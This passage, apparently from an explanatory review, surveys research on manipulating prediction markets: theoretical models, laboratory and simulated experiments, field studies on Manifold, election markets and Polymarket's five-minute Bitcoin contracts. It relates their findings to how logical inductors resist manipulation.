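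In one model, the company trades once, and then an honest trader, Bob, trades once. The company can sometimes convince Bob by overpaying, even though he knows about its outside interest.

Suppose a bad flu season has a 50 percent chance, and the company and Bob each have a separate clue that is right 70 percent of the time. The market uses the same payment rule as in the coin example, and the company also earns $2 for each percentage point of the final forecast. If Bob believes the company's clue points to a bad season, the final forecast will be about 34.5 points higher than if he believes it points the other way, so his belief is worth $69 to the company.

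If the company's clue points to a mild season, an honest report is 30 percent. Reporting 70 percent instead costs the company $34 on average in the market, so it would lie if Bob took such reports at face value. Reporting 83 percent would cost it about $69, and anything higher would cost more than it would gain by deceiving Bob. When the clue points to a bad season, the company can report 83 percent instead of the honest 70 and lose only about $5 on average, because the event is much more likely. Bob can then believe the report, and the final forecast uses both clues correctly. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory that able workers use costly education to distinguish themselves from less able ones.

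The method fails if a company with bad news would pay for a higher report than a company with good news would. This can happen because the company can also infer from its clue what Bob is likely to know, and so how much his belief is worth. Even when the method can work, there are other equilibria in which the company makes the same report whatever it knows, and Bob learns less.

It can also fail if Bob isn't sure whether the company has an outside interest. A trader with good news and no such interest would report 70 percent, having no reason to pay extra. A vaccine maker with bad news could then also report 70 percent and pass as that honest trader. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the outside incentive is uncertain and large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything the traders know.

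In the flu market, Bob learns less when he doubts the company's motives, because he cannot buy the company's clue. Uncertainty about the manipulator has the opposite effect in Hanson and Oprea's model, where it attracts people who can find out the truth for themselves.

### A manipulator who doesn't care about money

Huang and Shoham consider a more determined manipulator, who doesn't care about trading losses. Their example is an assistant professor who, shortly before a tenure decision, trades in a market on whether their own paper will get many citations. The manipulator has no information and wants only the highest possible final price. The manipulator trades first, and one honest trader follows.

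If the honest trader knows who the manipulator is, it ignores the manipulator's trade and no information is lost. If it suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the best possible news and the honest trader believes it. If it suspects manipulation but isn't sure, the manipulator can make a mistake by always claiming the best news. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the first trader is a manipulator, and an honest trader would have the best possible news only 1 percent of the time. If manipulators always claimed to have it, only about 1 percent of such claims would be true. A more modest claim would be more believable, so in equilibrium the manipulator may choose randomly among several kinds of very good news.

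All this depends on the manipulator trading first. If it trades last, it can set any price it likes.

Huang and Shoham propose a defence for markets where nobody suspects manipulation. The operator limits how far a trader can move the price in one turn and lets everyone trade repeatedly. Suppose the limit is 5 cents and the price starts at 50. An honest trader who thinks the share is worth 47 cents moves the price down 3 cents and stops, which reveals everything it knows. A manipulator pretending to have extreme news moves the price the full 5 cents turn after turn. The operator closes the market as soon as all traders but one have revealed their information, on the theory that the last one is probably the manipulator.

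The simulations testing this had two to four traders, each of whom could receive any of 100 signals. At small limits, the manipulator usually finished last, mostly in more than 80 percent of cases. In the best cases, stopping early reduced the error to about a tenth of what it would have been if trading had continued. The method worked less well when honest traders were also likely to have very good news, and too small a limit sometimes made the price worse.

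The simulated honest traders consider only their current trade, and the manipulator acts as if the market will run to the end. A manipulator who knew about the early stop might claim less extreme news to finish before an honest trader. The operator would then discard the honest trader's remaining information instead.

### What carries over to logical inductors

The traders on TradingFirm's list are fixed programs, and some of them buy when a price rises. A bluffer could mislead these programs, but a bluffer that faces only the firm gains less than 3 dollars over its lifetime. In Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model, deception stays profitable for as long as the secret lasts because the noise traders never run out of money. TradingFirm's programs have budgets, so those that keep losing money to bluffs eventually reach their limits and stop trading.

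Bluffing is also harder for a program on the list to keep secret. Alice's bluffs work because Bob can't tell when she is bluffing. A listed program has no private source of randomness, so another listed program can run a copy of it and work out its orders in advance. An outsider can use real randomness, but if its budget is limited, bluffing does not help it break the criterion.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, market makers subtract the orders they expect from a manipulator, which cancels the effect of the manipulator's average target on the price. Logical induction has no direct counterpart to this, because its MarketMaker algorithm doesn't interpret orders. Even a perfectly predictable purchase therefore moves the price unless other traders bet against it. In the earlier toy market for "1+1=2", the daily seller distorted the price even though its orders were predictable.

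The programs on the list also don't gather more information when the reward is higher, since each follows the same instructions whatever it stands to win. People outside the algorithm can, and in mathematics they would mostly be paying for computing time and expert work. If a manipulator with a million dollars held the price of a true conjecture at 50 cents, a mathematician might rent a supercomputer, look for a proof and buy shares. The deductive process might have reached a proof eventually anyway, but the manipulator's money could bring the price to its correct value years sooner.

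## Laboratory and simulated markets with manipulators

The equilibrium models assume that traders correctly predict how a manipulator will behave. To test this, economists have set up small markets in which participants trade for real money and some of them earn more if they distort the price. The experimenter knows what the asset is worth and who is manipulating, which is rarely true of a real market. In the earliest experiments the manipulators did almost no harm, but in later ones they removed most of the information from the price.

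### Manipulators who bear their own trading losses

Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran the first such experiment in 2006. Twelve people traded an asset with three possible values. Half of them knew one value the asset did not have, and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. In some sessions, six of the twelve also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, and the others knew that these traders wanted a high price. Prices were no less accurate in these sessions. The other six allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade.

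Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added five forecasters who watched the market but could not trade. Eight traders exchanged tickets worth 0 or 100 units, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. In the manipulation sessions, four traders earned a bonus of up to 200 units on top of their trading profits, and the bonus was larger the closer the forecasts came to a target of 0 or 100. A target of 100 raised the average price by 7 points, while a target of 0 had no effect. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

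These forecasters could see every bid, offer and trade as it happened. The public often sees only a price chart, so Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, showed charts from the same sessions to new forecasters. The table gives their estimates for rounds in which six of the eight clues pointed the same way. A forecast counts as correct if it matches what someone who knew all eight clues would predict.

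| What the forecasters saw | Correct without manipulators | Correct with manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, offer and trade, live | 74% | 68% |
| Price chart | 69% | 53% |
| Price chart, deciding in groups of three | 60% | 51% |

Forecasters who saw only a chart of a manipulated market did no better than chance. The drop from 74 to 68 percent among those who watched live is also statistically significant, so manipulation may have harmed their forecasts somewhat too.

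### Manipulators who have nothing to lose

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, deliberately favored the manipulator. They used the same kind of tickets and clues, with eight ordinary traders who started each round with 300 units. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the cash, and knew what the tickets were worth. The manipulator's pay depended on the mistakes of 30 forecasters, not on trading profits or losses. A round paid $12.50 if the forecasters staked everything on the wrong outcome and $6.25 if they staked half. The other participants knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

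The correlation between the average price and the price that the clues justified was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.02 in the manipulation session. With a manipulator, worthless tickets traded at an average of 55 and tickets worth 100 at 59. Without one, the averages were 61 and 71, so even undisturbed prices were a rather poor guide. Forecasters with experience of earlier sessions did no better than chance, and novices tended to back the wrong outcome.

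The standing bids and offers remained informative. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the bids and offers. The most successful forecasters followed the balance between bids and offers instead of the price. A manipulator who knew this could presumably place misleading orders as well, a possibility that Deck and colleagues leave open.

The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70 percent of their rounds, although they had no reason to care about profit, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9 percent. These manipulators knew the true value, but a manipulator can also profit without inside information. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, Veiga and Vorsatz used a robot that bought shares early in each round and sold them later. Twelve people traded in the market, and three of them knew whether the asset's value was high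 or low. When the value was low, the robot made the final price significantly higher. In a follow-up, *Aggregation and dissemination of information in experimental asset markets*, the robot raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest value and the insiders knew this for certain, but it still made money.

A manipulator may also need the price to be wrong only at one moment. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, studied traders who want to raise the last price of the day, as a fund manager might if fees depend on it. Twelve people traded an asset worth 20, 40 or 80 units, with clues like those in the 2006 experiment. In half of the rounds, one of them was a manipulator who had the same cash, shares and kind of clue as everyone else, but earned

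15 × (closing price − median price) + 250 units.

The others knew this formula and knew that some rounds would have a manipulator.

The manipulators typically sold shares in the middle of a round to raise cash, then bought heavily in the last ten seconds. They increased the average pricing error by 4.8 units over the round and by 10.3 units in the final ten seconds. The latter increase equals 13 percent of the asset's value when it was worth 80, and 52 percent when it was worth 20. Some traders seem to have offered extra shares near the end in the hope of selling to a manipulator at a high price, but not enough to prevent the distortion.

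Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also tested a penalty. If at least eight of the other eleven traders guessed that the manipulator had traded, the manipulator had to pay the amount it would otherwise have gained. Under this rule, 22 percent of potential manipulators chose not to trade, and the rest traded less aggressively. Prices were then not significantly less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

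### Funds, incentives or knowledge

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Manipulators | Do they bear trading losses? | What the others knew | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | 6 of 12 traders | Yes | Manipulators were present and wanted a high price | No loss of accuracy |
| Oprea and colleagues | 4 of 8 traders | Yes | Manipulators were present, with a target that varied | Up 7 points for a target of 100 |
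| Deck and colleagues | 1 of 9 traders, with a third of the cash | No | A manipulator might be present | Almost no information left |
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | 1 of 12 traders, with no extra cash | No | A manipulator might be present and would want a high closing price | Error up 4.8 units, and 10.3 at the close |

Extra money does not seem to be the main explanation. Deck and colleagues ran a control session without manipulators in which they gave every trader 450 units, to match the total cash in a market with a manipulator. The correlation was still 0.59. One person holding a third of the cash could still have an effect, but the closing-price manipulators did harm with no more money than anyone else.

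Knowing the direction of the manipulation was not enough to protect the price either. Traders in the closing-price experiment knew that any manipulator would push the price up, as in the 2006 experiment. But they did not know whether a manipulator was present, and when one was, only 49 percent of their guesses about it were right. This uncertainty probably made the price harder to correct.

Incentives are the most likely explanation. In both experiments where manipulators did serious harm, their pay did not depend on their trading losses. In Hanson and Oprea's model, this would correspond to a manipulator who cares far more about the price than about profit. Where manipulators bore their own losses, several of them also shared the same goal, so each could hope that the others would take the losses needed to distort the price.

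The experiments also differed in what they paid manipulators to do. In half of Oprea and colleagues' rounds, the manipulators' target happened to be the true value, so successful manipulation would have improved the forecasts. Deck and colleagues' manipulators always wanted the forecasts to be wrong. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš attribute the harm in their market to the incentives they gave, particularly the focus on the closing price, which is easier to move than the price over a whole round.

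The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no experiment changed only who bore the losses. Deck and colleagues' manipulators usually made money, so a rule that charged them for losses might not have stopped them. They had also traded in an earlier session, while their opponents were beginners. All 20 rounds with manipulators took place in one session, with the same eight ordinary traders.

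The experiments also leave out the process that limits manipulation in a logical inductor, where traders who recognize a false price win money from the manipulator and can bet more the next time. Deck and colleagues reset everyone's cash and shares after each round, as did Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, so a trader who beat the manipulator in one round had no extra money to oppose it in the next.

### What suspicion does to trust

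Manipulators can also do considerable harm when they bear their own losses, if the outside reward is large enough. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 196 markets, each with eight traders and four managers who used the prices to choose a policy. Each of three possible states had a security that paid 10 units if that state was the true one. Half of the traders could rule out one of the two false states, and the other half could rule out the other.

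After seeing the prices, the managers voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. Each manager gained 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not, and gained 100 under the status quo. In markets with manipulators, two of the eight traders earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for a state that the two knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other policies. The manipulators kept their trading profits and losses, but their initial cash and securities were worth only 250 units, so even losing all of it would have been small compared with the 1,000 units they earned for success.

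In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether each market had manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50 percent chance. The price is right in this table if the security for the true state had the highest closing price:

| Market | Price right | Managers' votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% |
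| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, and people suspected them | 68% | 58% |

Suspicion alone made managers less willing to follow the highest price, although it did not make that price less reliable. In markets where manipulation was suspected but absent, managers would have earned an average of 374 units by always following the highest price. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37 percent less.

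When manipulators were present, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo. Following the highest price would still have paid more than that on average. But many managers voted for a policy that the prices did not favour, and these votes made up 30 percent of the total when everyone knew about the manipulators. The gap between the top two prices could have helped managers decide when to trust the market. In 28 markets with manipulators, the highest price was at least four times the second highest, and it indicated the right policy in 25 of them.

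In the closing-price experiment, suspicion also affected the traders. When a manipulator was possible but absent, prices stayed about as accurate as before, though the bid-ask spread widened and people traded less. The penalty for manipulators restored accuracy but not willingness to trade. The logical induction criterion does not cover this loss because it depends only on prices, not on whether anyone acts on them.

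### A simulated market with one very rich trader

It is expensive to run a laboratory market many times with different amounts of money for the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) does this by computer. In its agent-based model, where each trader follows its own simple rules, 100 ordinary traders bet on an election alongside one "whale", a trader with a large share of the money.

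At each step, the ordinary traders receive noisy signals about the current state of public opinion, which serves as the true value. They differ in budget, attitude to risk, expertise, which determines how accurate their signals are, and stubbornness *s*, which determines how slowly they change their minds:

new valuation = (1 − *s*) × signal + *s* × old valuation.

Each trader then places the order that maximizes its expected utility at the current price, and the price rises or falls with net demand. The whale never learns, and in the main test it always values a share at 60 cents, about 10 cents more than the expected true value. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's portion of the market's capital in increments of 10 percentage points and ran 100 simulations of 100 steps at each level.

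The whale needed about 40 percent of the capital to cause what Smart and colleagues consider a meaningful error, which made it about 67 times as rich as the average ordinary trader. They stress that this threshold depends on the model's settings. A formula that they derive for the steady state shows how much it depends on the whale's opinion. As in a Kelly market, the price settles at the average belief, weighted by wealth. If *ρ* is the whale's share of the capital and the other traders are right on average, then

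price − true value = *ρ* × (whale's valuation − true value).

A whale that holds 40 percent of the capital and values the share 10 cents too high raises the price by 4 cents. If the true value is 50 cents, a whale with only 10 percent of the capital that valued the share at a dollar would raise the price by 5 cents. A determined manipulator would therefore need much less than 40 percent of the capital to cause the same error. The formula matched simulations in which Smart and colleagues gave the whale half the capital and varied its bias.

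How long a distortion lasts depends on the other traders. Smart and colleagues also let them *herd*, which means giving some weight *h* to the market price when they update their valuations. In simulations where the whale had 30 percent of the capital, small and moderate amounts of herding made little difference to how quickly the price recovered from a shock. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and oscillated. According to an approximate analysis, the error from a single shock dies away if the average of

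*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*,

weighted by the traders' budgets, is below 1. This quantity is the weight that traders put on the price and their own old opinions, so the condition holds as long as some of the money belongs to traders who still respond to new evidence. With *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3, for example, it is 0.65, which leaves a weight of 0.35 for new signals.

The whale in this model is mistaken. It has no outside reason to want a high price, and the other traders do not suspect it or try to work out what it is doing. Well-informed traders profit from its mistakes, but the model has only one election, so they cannot use their winnings to bet against the whale in a later one.

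## Manipulation of real prediction markets

Participants in a laboratory market have little to do except watch the price, whereas traders on a public prediction market choose among thousands of questions and may not look at a particular price for weeks. The effect of manipulation is also hard to measure on a public market, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, addressed this problem by manipulating hundreds of markets themselves, in random directions.

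### Random trades in 817 markets

The experiment took place on Manifold, a site where users create markets on questions about topics such as elections, wars and artificial intelligence. Traders use a currency called mana to trade with an automated market maker. At the time, they could not exchange mana for dollars, but 100 mana bought a $1 donation to charity. Manifold also ranked traders by their profits. Its prices were fairly reliable, in that events priced near 40 percent happened about 40 percent of the time.

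Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another and did nothing in the third. Every market had at least 10 traders, and moving its price would have cost at most 200 mana ($2). They recorded each price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

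The trades created a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. Much of it was still there two months later:

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

Among the 771 markets still open after 60 days, the remaining share was 59 percent. The 60-day figures are less precise than the earlier ones because prices had moved for many other reasons by then. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.6-point gap runs from about 3 to 8 points.

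A gap of 5.6 points means the average manipulated price was still off by about 2.8 points. If the price would otherwise have been accurate, an error of that size adds only 0.0008 to its expected squared error, compared with 0.25 for a correct forecast of a coin toss. The distortion would matter little to most people who read the price. It matters more to someone who plans to act once the price passes a certain level, if the price is already close to that level.

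### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi expected prices to recover faster in busy markets and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could find another estimate. The table shows how much of the shock remained after a week. Except for Metaculus, it compares markets above and below the median.

| Feature | Left in markets with the feature, or more of it | Left in the others |
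|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Total trading so far | 69% | 81% |
| Comments | 69% | 84% |
| Number of traders | 67% | 83% |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level. The difference for total trading is not significant at the 10 percent level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so a market with many traders may have recovered faster for another reason, such as having a better-known question. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the shock remained after a week.

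In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, which users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, moving prices up or down by 4 points. The 8-point gap between raised and lowered markets shrank to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 points (58 percent of the original gap) after six days. This recovery looks faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and the markets were busier. When they compared only markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, recoveries were roughly similar for both currencies, so redeemability does not seem to have made much difference.

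### Why traders leave an error in place

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders disagree about an event's probability and dislike risk. Each trader buys "yes" shares if the price is below their own estimate and "no" shares if it is above. When a manipulator raises the price from 50 to 55 cents, every trader wants fewer "yes" shares or more "no" shares, so their trades push the price back down.

The price does not return all the way to 50 cents, because the traders have limited money and will take on more risk only if the price makes it worthwhile. The basic simulation had 11 traders with equal wealth, whose estimates ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent. They reversed about 40 percent of the shock, which left the price near 53 cents. With 61 traders and correspondingly more money, they reversed 82 percent.

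The price recovers even less if traders learn from it. The model represents this with a learning rate *λ* between 0 and 1:

new estimate = *λ* × price + (1 − *λ*) × original estimate.

Suppose a trader's original estimate is 50 percent and the manipulated price is 55 cents. With *λ* = 0.6, the trader's new estimate is 53 percent. The share now seems overpriced by 2 cents instead of 5, so the trader bets less against it. In the simulations with 11 traders, this learning rate reduced the long-run recovery from 40 to 26 percent, and *λ* = 0.8 reduced it to 16 percent. With *λ* = 1 the price did not recover, because every trader accepted it as correct.

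Learning from a price is usually sensible because it reflects what other people know. The mistake here is to treat a random purchase as informed. Traders who can check Metaculus need to rely less on the price, which would explain why markets with Metaculus forecasts recovered faster. But the experiment did not measure what traders believed. Prices would also stay wrong if nobody was paying attention, and the slow recovery in markets with little recent trading fits that explanation just as well.

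### Racetracks and elections

Earlier field studies found that manipulated prices recovered within minutes, hours or days. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed racetrack bets of $500 and $1,000 and then cancelled them. Racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of the money, so the bets visibly changed the horse's odds relative to those of a similar horse. They attracted slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect seems to have vanished within about 20.

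Camerer concluded in a 1996 working paper that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. In the published article, he suggests more cautiously that some bettors did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied three election markets. The oldest was the betting market in New York between 1880 and 1944, where party officials bet openly and newspapers often printed the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 published accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. After the 19 accusations of outright manipulation, the odds mostly returned to near their earlier level within days, although the effects seemed to last longer in state and local races. A published accusation does not prove manipulation, and real news may have caused some of the changes in the odds.

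The second market was on the betting site TradeSports. On October 15, 2004, a single trader's sales cut the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 points within a few minutes. Three minutes after the sales ended, their effect was no longer statistically detectable. An earlier drop of 13 points took about 45 minutes to fade. The October trader may still have got what they wanted, since they invested about $20,000 and the drop was reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

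For the third study, one of the two economists made 11 planned trades before the 2000 presidential election on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. The economist used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to favour. The trades totalled $3,116, or about 2 percent of all trading in these markets. They raised prices by about 4 percent on average in the first half hour. Half of this effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

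The Iowa exchange had one market on who would win the popular vote and another on each party's share of it. News about the candidates should affect both. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the purchases for news. When they traded in both at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect on prices lasted about a day.

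### Why the results differ

Camerer's experiment differed from Rasooly and Rozzi's because he cancelled his bets. Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so the odds return to normal by themselves unless other bettors have reacted. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place, so the price could recover only if other people traded against them.

Racetrack bettors also had less reason to think an early bet reflected inside information. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a large bet on a horse reduces its payout, so someone with inside information should wait until just before the race to avoid attracting other bets. Rasooly and Rozzi add that races are repeated events, so bettors may already broadly agree on the odds. In their model, traders who agree beforehand reverse more of a price shock.

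The election markets attracted much more attention than a typical question on Manifold. People traded more than $15 million on the 2004 presidential election at TradeSports, and modern election traders can consult polls. Recent trading and, less certainly, an outside estimate sped up recovery on Manifold, so the price in a closely watched election market should recover quickly.

A sudden 44-point fall without any news also looks suspicious, while a 5-point change looks plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large shocks would fade faster for this reason, though they tested only small ones. The size of the shocks does not explain the quick recovery in Iowa, where the trades typically moved prices by only a few cents.

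The Iowa results show that most of the effect disappeared quickly, but 11 trades on a single election cannot rule out a small lasting effect, because ordinary price changes would hide it. Rasooly and Rozzi could average out such changes across hundreds of unrelated questions.

It is unclear how long a small price shock would last in a market worth many millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that it might last longer than in a smaller market, because reversing it would cost more and because other traders would think an expensive trade was better informed. They did not test this, and the markets in their sample with more trading recovered faster.

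### Moving Bitcoin to win a five-minute bet

On Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, some traders seem to have changed the event being bet on, whereas the manipulators in all the studies above only moved a market's price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A service that combines prices from many exchanges supplies both values. Someone holding "up" shares can therefore try to win by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds, which is a real instance of the outcome manipulation that economists had modelled.

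The Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for these bets. In a typical period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But the manipulator needs to move Bitcoin's price only briefly, and the median price change over five minutes was less than 0.07 percent.

To find periods with unusual late trading, Dai and colleagues compare the net amount of Bitcoin that traders bought or sold on Binance in the last ten seconds with the typical amount earlier in the same period:

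push intensity = net trading in the last 10 seconds ÷ median net trading in a 10-second interval earlier in the period.

Neither amount depends on the direction of the trades. Dai and colleagues label a period "manipulated" if its score is in the top tenth (at least 16). Of the 16,073 periods between February 12 and April 8, 2026, 1,613 met this threshold.

The score does not use the Polymarket odds or the result of the bet, which prevents some circular reasoning. But it measures unusual trading, not intent. The cut-off flags a tenth of the periods regardless of how many involved manipulation. A modest order in a quiet period can produce a high score, and so can a reaction to real news.

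In ordinary periods, a side that Polymarket priced at 90 percent or higher ten seconds before the end lost only 1 percent of the time. In the labelled periods where late Bitcoin trading went against that side, it lost 34 percent of the time. This result alone does not prove manipulation, because large orders move the price of Bitcoin whatever the reason for them.

The price movements afterwards are more informative, because a price change caused by news should last. When the odds on Polymarket were close to even, about a quarter of the last-second change in Bitcoin's price reversed within ten seconds, compared with about a tenth otherwise. Late trading also increased most when the odds were close to even, which is when a small push was most likely to decide the bet.

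Dai and colleagues also consider whether market makers were simply buying or selling Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they had sold. They argue that a contract priced above 90 cents hardly responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost no risk to offset. Yet trades in the last ten seconds often overturned these bets.

### Who gained and who lost

Because the blockchain records every Polymarket trade, Dai and colleagues could calculate the profits of each account, or wallet. They classify a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled periods and made at least $2,000 in them. The figures are before fees:

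| Group | Wallets | Labelled periods | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The first group profited in the labelled periods partly because of how the group was defined. Its wallets roughly broke even in other periods, which suggests that they were not simply better traders, but some may have been lucky. The records also do not show who placed the Bitcoin orders on Binance.

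A change in Polymarket's rules provides a better test. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the bets on average prices, over 30 seconds at first and over 60 seconds a week later. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the final figure by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, late Bitcoin trading increased about 3.3 times as much when the odds were close to even as in other periods. In the 79 days after the switch to 60 seconds, there was no significant difference. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate manipulation, because news about Bitcoin should not depend on how Polymarket settles its bets.

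Dai and colleagues also identified 921 suspected manipulator wallets in the 79 days before the change. These wallets made $7.4 million in labelled periods before the change and $8,000 afterwards. Some decline was likely anyway, because wallets chosen for their past profits include some that were lucky, and because only 323 of the 921 were still trading.

A longer betting period also seems to reduce manipulation. Late Bitcoin trading rose by only about 7 percent when Polymarket's similar fifteen-minute contract settled, compared with 50 percent for the five-minute contract. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move too far from its starting price for a small push to change the result.

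### How conditions differ from those of a logical inductor

These studies can show only how large a price distortion is and how long it lasts, both of which depend on who is available to correct it. They cannot show that a market violates the logical induction criterion, because no finite record of prices can.

Unlike the programs in TradingFirm, people have to decide which prices to watch. The Manifold markets had an average of 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets, and those traders had little reason to keep watching. Suppose a manipulator spent the full 200 mana to raise a price from 50 to 55 percent. The manipulator would receive about 381 shares at an average price of 52.5 percent. Someone who knew that 50 percent was right could expect to earn about 0.025 mana per share by reversing the trade, or less than 10 mana in total, which is worth about ten cents as a donation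 to charity. The same calculation for the average trade in the redeemable markets gives about 60 cents.

Slow settlement also delays the winnings of traders who correct prices, as it does in a logical inductor. Only 46 of the 817 Manifold markets had settled after 60 days, so very few traders had collected winnings to bet against the next error. Limits on stakes can slow correction too. The Iowa exchange's $500 limit restrains a rich manipulator, but it also restrains the traders who would oppose one. Budgeter, by contrast, lets a trader who corrects prices successfully keep betting its winnings.

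On Manifold, traders move after the market maker, which is the reverse of the order with MarketMaker. The automated market maker's formula is public, so a trader can see exactly how far an order will move the price before placing it. A manipulator can act at any time without warning, and on Polymarket, someone pushing the price in the last ten seconds left other traders almost no time to respond.

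MarketMaker's limit on an outsider's gains rises with how much other outsiders can lose. More than 240,000 wallets traded Polymarket's five-minute contract in two months. Even if MarketMaker had set the prices, the limit would have done little to restrain the manipulators, because so many wallets were bringing in money.
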